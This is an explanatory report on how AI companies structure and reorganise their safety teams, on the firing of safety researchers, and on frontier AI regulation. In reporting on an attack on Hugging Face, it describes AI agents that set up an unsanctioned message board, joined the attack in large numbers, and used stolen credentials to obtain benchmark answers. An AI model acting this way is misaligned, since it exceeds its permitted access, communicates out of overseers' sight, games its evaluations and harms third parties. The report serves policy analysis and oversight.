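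Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and in March 2023 Microsoft laid off those who remained, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. Platformer had a recording of the 2022 meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the cuts. He said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were putting "very, very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and that more of the team's work would move into product groups.

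Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI when it closed the team, and the total number of people working on responsible AI rose that year. But an employee told Platformer that product staff who read the office's principles did not know how to apply them, and that the closed team had shown them how. The company's current network of champions does a similar job.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, The Information reported. Most of its members went to the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could carry out its plans. If so, Meta lost less independent oversight than the team's name suggests.

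OpenAI closed Superalignment, its team for controlling AI much smarter than people, in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. The company told Bloomberg it would integrate the group more deeply into its research. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024).

Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, which Sam Altman would lead, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). IT Brew reported that three other directors joined him, along with the chief scientist and the heads of several safety and security teams. Most of the members were therefore judging their own work or their staff's. That September OpenAI made it a committee of the board and Altman left, which removed the most obvious conflict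 of interest.

In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led this work, resigned and cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. A team like his depends on publishing more than most teams do, because much of its advice is for people outside the company.

Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each described closing at least one team as a way of spreading its work among product or research teams. They said where the people went, but not how much time those people still spent on safety a year later. An engineer who moves to a product team with a promise that she will keep testing for bias may find that her new manager gives priority to other work.

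### Google's team moves into DeepMind, then out

In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group, which was investing in more tests. Pichai said the changes would make it clearer who was responsible at each stage and improve communication between the people working on models and those working on products.

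Google had already begun to change the Responsible Innovation team by then. In 2023 the team carried out more than 500 reviews, or about two every working day, according to BTW Media. Gennai, who had founded the team, left suddenly around the start of 2024, and Google restructured it. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form.

In August 2026 Google also changed DeepMind's leadership. Demis Hassabis, who had run the laboratory since its founding, gave up daily management to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. In their announcement, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) wrote about accelerating the work and did not mention the responsibility teams. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence.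 One called the change a small step in an existing trend.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles public policy and lobbying. The Journal had seen an internal email and messages between employees. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the Journal's report, and DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the transfer to early September.

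The team did some of the work of both a responsible-AI team and a frontier safety team. It tested whether models could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

Some members feared that they would see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, and so might fail to ask the right research questions or miss a new danger. They also worried about the independence of their research. Several were alarmed enough to ask to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

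Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

In 2024 Google argued that it was bringing the staff closer to the models, and in 2026 that it was bringing them closer to other responsibility teams. Both help. People who work on similar risks can share tests and avoid duplicating work, and a larger group may get an executive's attention more easily. But the members' main fear was about access to the developers, which Google's statement does not address.

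The staff were predicting harm rather than reporting it, and people who dislike a reorganisation tend to expect the worst from it. But they knew first-hand how they found out about changes to a model. Google's safety framework relies on somebody noticing a material improvement in a model's capabilities. A tester who works beside the developers may hear about it in conversation, while one in another division depends on someone remembering to tell her.

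Google's history gives each side some support. The Responsible Innovation team managed hundreds of reviews a year while based in global affairs, so a unit there can handle many formal reviews. But checking a project against a list of principles takes less access than testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Testers may need a version of the model without safeguards, a lot of computing power and advice from the people who trained it.

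Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published about a month after the planned transfer, covered weapons in detail, so the move did not stop this work. It's too early to conclude more, because staff had probably done much of the testing for Argon while they were still in DeepMind.

### OpenAI merges safety with research

OpenAI took nearly the opposite course in July 2026, when its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, a new position. The same week, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was preparing to leave after two years in the job, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which drew on an article in Wired. His responsibilities had included training models to behave well and testing them for dangerous capabilities.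 Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head.

Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The arrangement gives safety staff a manager who knows what the researchers are planning and can change it, but that manager's aims may conflict. If a training run has to stop for a safety test, Glaese is responsible for both the test and some of the research it delays.

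#### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and had designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, and that the work continues. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found no sign that anyone had lost their job. OpenAI added that its leaders for these subjects, and for AI self-improvement, report to Jain. It had not previously said that she was in charge of this work.

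They disagree about whether there is still a Preparedness team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin based her original article on it and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The dispute may be partly about the meaning of "team". If a company keeps a team's name, budget and weekly meeting but gives its members different managers, an employee might reasonably say the team is gone while a spokesperson says it still exists.

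In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team now had a full picture of the risks. OpenAI's answer suggests that Jain does, but she runs the rest of the company's safety work as well. The Safety Advisory Group also sees test results from every subject before a major release. Neither Jain nor the group is quite the same as a team whose members work on these risks together every day.

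A complete picture matters because some dangers span several subjects. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents built their own message board, although the company had not enabled communication between them. Blueprint for Free Speech, citing OpenAI's account, reports that around 700 then joined the attack. A cybersecurity specialist might have measured how well one agent could break into a server, and a loss-of-control researcher might have looked at whether agents obey their limits. To foresee this attack, somebody had to consider both questions, as well as what hundreds of agents could do together.

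The attack happened before the reported breakup, so the new structure did not cause it, and having a Preparedness team was not enough to prevent it.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to the Journal, they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and broken the trust essential to its work. The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

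The three gave their own account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, covers the letter. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation group. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published its findings in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details.

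Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

On 9 October OpenAI repeated, again without giving details, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

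Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three or that it had invited METR in. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher might send an evaluator a document through the wrong channel, and a company that already found him inconvenient might punish him more harshly than it would a colleague who made the same mistake. To judge, an outsider would need to see the material, the instructions the three had received about METR, and how OpenAI had dealt with similar cases. OpenAI could show these to an independent reviewer without publishing them.

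OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over an alleged leak before, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team in 2024. He said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner also said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that interviewers had asked him about his team's loyalty to the company before he was fired. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal.

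Google also accused Mitchell of mishandling documents. These similarities do not prove a hidden motive. Safety researchers often handle secret information and deal with outsiders, so they have more chances than most engineers to break a confidentiality rule. For the same reason, a vague rule is more dangerous to them. An employee who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed is safest saying very little, so the evaluator learns less.

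The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly on safety. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is the word of people who had just lost their jobs. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside it. A separate safety department would not have protected the researchers, since OpenAI would still have been their employer. Whistleblower law determines what legal protection such staff have.

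### Embedding or a separate team

The main argument for embedding safety staff in product teams is that safety work costs less and is more effective when it starts early. Microsoft's developers, for example, could filter the training data for MAI-Image-1 before they trained it. A reviewer who saw only the finished model could have added filters or asked the team to start again at great expense. Product teams have often consulted ethics staff only after training.

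Embedded staff also know how their colleagues built a system, which helps them decide where to look for problems. A tester who knew that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training had a reason to check for flattery, while a tester who received only the finished model would have had to notice the flattery in conversation.

A company can get early review without embedding reviewers in product teams. Sony and Microsoft have compulsory procedures that involve their central offices at the planning stage, though both offices still rely on what the product teams tell them.

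The argument for a separate team is that a product team that succeeds by launching quickly has a reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably, even if everyone on it is honest. The expert testers who were uneasy about the GPT-4o update needed a standard other than popularity to judge it by, but they did not need to work in a separate department.

A separate team can also compare risks across the company. If five product groups each accept a small weakness in the same filter, a central reviewer may realise that an attacker could use it against all five products. A specialist embedded in one group would probably see the weakness only in that group's product. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works across many products, can use what it learns from one attack in the next test.

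But separate teams have often had little power. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power, and Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections. In both cases, the team depended on executives with other priorities.

OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, about two months after the merger. The decision is the best evidence that safety staff can have influence inside a research organisation. Their position there may have helped by giving them early access and a manager whom the researchers had to listen to. But the attack on Hugging Face had also put the company under unusual scrutiny, so the same staff might have prevailed under the old structure.

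Little of this evidence isolates the effect of structure. Companies tend to reorganise while they are changing leaders, cutting costs or hurrying to catch up with a rival, and any of these could affect safety work by itself. The interviews with practitioners also can't show how many faults a company would have caught under a different structure.

Frequent moves also break up the personal relationships that ethics staff rely on, wherever the team ends up. Google moved responsible-AI staff into DeepMind in April 2024 and planned to move a responsibility team out again 29 months later. At OpenAI, Jain became the third head of safety systems in about two years. A new manager has to learn which tests matter and which colleagues will help, and product teams have to find out who to ask.

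The evidence supports dividing the work between teams in different parts of the company more than it supports choosing one structure for everyone. People who design safeguards and look for early faults seem to do best close to the engineers, as long as their managers give them time for this work. People who judge whether the results are good enough need some independence from the launch schedule, and a right to access the model without relying on the developers' goodwill. Policy and legal staff can write rules well from outside the engineering teams, but testers probably lose more than they gain by joining policy and legal teams.

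Google could use its own records to check whether its responsibility staff were right to worry about access. It knows how long before release they first got access to each Gemini model while they were in DeepMind, and it could compare those times with the ones for the models that follow Argon. Shorter times would show the staff were right to worry, while unchanged times would give Google a much better answer than the one it gave in August.

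## What laws and outside evaluators require

Google could move its responsibility team and OpenAI could close Superalignment without asking any regulator. The laws that cover frontier models in December 2026 leave such choices to the company. They mostly require it to describe how it handles severe risks, do what it described, and report serious incidents.

### The European, Californian and New York rules

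The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them.

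The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and others have to show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

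Unlike the American laws, that chapter deals directly with a team's resources. Management must make sure the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't say how much is appropriate, and the closest it comes to a minimum is its guideline of 20 business days for most tests.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. They must also update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). A California State Assembly committee recorded that the bill's sponsors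 had dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. New York still requires slightly more than California does. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and the company has much less time to report an incident.

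| Subject | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
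| Staff and budget | "Appropriate" resources, under the code | No requirement | No requirement |
| Testing before release | Required; the code suggests 20 business days for most tests | The assessments in the company's own framework | The same as California |
| Published framework | Goes to the regulator; a public summary where necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
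| Whistleblowers | Protected when they report breaches of the Act | Protected when they go to regulators or their employer | No clause of its own |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Documents rather than minimums

Both American laws require a document, but neither sets a minimum number of safety staff, a budget or a length of testing, and neither gives a safety team the power to stop a release. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, a large developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer chooses who makes that decision. It must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could apparently report that none were.

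Either state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a company promised its testers 20 working days with every final model, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty for giving them less time. This gives companies a reason to make weaker promises. New York lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That rule would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to stop training.

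The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine equals about 80 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

Reporting duties depend on what counts as an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July used stolen credentials to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI might not have had to report the attack even if the RAISE Act had been in force. Most of the Act's "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack would probably have qualified only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the attack met these conditions.

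The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened, so a company that monitors its models badly may get a later deadline. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own testing.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal only with catastrophic risks from the largest models. They may help a frontier safety team get resources, but they don't help a Meta reviewer checking a change to teenagers' accounts. Privacy law covers some of that work, and the EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

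California's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it fits frontier safety staff unusually well. These employees may report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to regulators or their employer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The permitted recipients do not include outside evaluators, which matters for staff who deal with METR, as did one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

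### How outside evaluators get access

Evaluators such as METR usually get access because a company invites them. The company chooses which model they test, how long they have and which internal documents they see. Government institutes have relied on agreements too. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. In Europe, however, the Commission can demand access to a model during an investigation and fine a company that refuses.

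Deng and colleagues argue that evaluators whom a company funds or commissions are not truly independent, because the company chooses the assessments and controls their terms. METR has said it takes no payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Taking no payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs the company to invite it back.

These terms limit how well an evaluator can check an internal team. Apollo Research, for example, couldn't insist on a fourth day with GPT-6 Astra. Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to check the evaluator. Outsiders can't judge the withheld examples behind METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring.

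In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent.

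Evaluators who already work inside the company don't have to wait for a near-final model a week before launch. They can also ask staff why a test changed or why nobody acted on a warning. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic's evaluators have less authority, though, because they are there under a voluntary promise, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away.

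On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

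### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate limit. Fortune linked the letter to alarm over the attack on Hugging Face. A shared limit could help companies' safety staff, because executives who agreed to a delay would worry less about falling behind rivals.

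In a September letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests they did not think their own laws were enough (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei's proposals became more demanding during the year. In June he called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added that each frontier developer should engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports.

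At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible federal legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main terms:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
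- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- The government could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process.
- A much more capable model could not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.

These risk assessments would come earlier than Google DeepMind's full assessment, which its own rules require only before an external release.

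The waiting period would give safety staff a minimum time for review that a launch date can't shorten, which no current law does. But it would restrict only a model's use for AI research, not its sale, so a company could release a model on the day it finished training and still comply. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. If a 90-day wait began at release, and new models came out as often as OpenAI's flagship models did in mid-2026, a model could not contribute to its immediate successor.

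Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but thinks it is too short. His group's median estimate, with wide uncertainty, is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development now and seek an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

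### The charge of regulatory capture

The November plan drew criticism outside Anthropic, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the industry they are meant to control, according to Axios. In September, Sacks had already portrayed alarm about AI as a political ploy for the major companies, Hallas (2026) wrote in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

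The objection has some force. Testing, documentation and embedded evaluators take up a much larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. Rules based on what Anthropic already does would also require fewer changes from Anthropic than from its competitors. If an agency licensed only a few evaluators, newcomers might have to wait for one.

The best reply is that much of the burden would fall on the leading companies. The Californian and New York laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and a federal law could do the same. The waiting period would most disadvantage the company with the strongest new model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company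 trying to use regulation to protect itself would more likely ask for limits on state laws and protection from lawsuits. Influence over the rules can also make them too weak. In California, opponents' objections led to a bill with no audits and fewer companies under its heaviest duties.

This doesn't settle who would write the details, such as the definition of "significantly" more capable. Large companies can afford more lobbyists than small ones, and a small company that grows quickly could cross the revenue threshold before building a safety team.

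Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. The EU's new strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. The prospect of paying damages could persuade a product team to listen to its reviewers, and no agency would have to judge the model first. But a court acts after the harm, and someone has to trace that harm to the product. Reviewers' written warnings could also become evidence against the company, which gives managers a reason to discourage them.

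### What regulation does inside a company

Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe regulation as a powerful way to get money and staff for responsible-AI work. Practitioners tell managers that the company needs the work to operate in a regulated market, an argument that is easier to defend in a budget meeting than an appeal to ethics. It works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. Even a law that isn't yet in force can lead a company to create jobs and review procedures.

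Privacy came first in each of four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and it is also the area with the longest-established rules. European practitioners, who often mention EU law, were more aware of responsible AI in general. Both findings fit what practitioners say about how they win arguments, but neither proves that the law caused the difference, and greater awareness does not necessarily mean more staff or time.

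The same review describes how regulation can turn into form-filling. In finance, healthcare and human resources, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise. Deng and colleagues compare this with how employers responded to American anti-discrimination law, by setting up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence even if little else had changed. They think something similar may already be happening in responsible AI.

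Practitioners told researchers that a lack of resources threatened to turn their reviews into box-checking. A law that requires more documents but not more staff could make the problem worse if the few specialists who could test a model spend their time on paperwork instead. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators require or encourage dedicated roles, training and clear ways to escalate a concern. They also want companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they found.

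The RAISE Act sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that may consider additional reporting requirements to improve safety and transparency. The state could therefore ask for figures on staff and testing time, which companies rarely publish, without passing another law.
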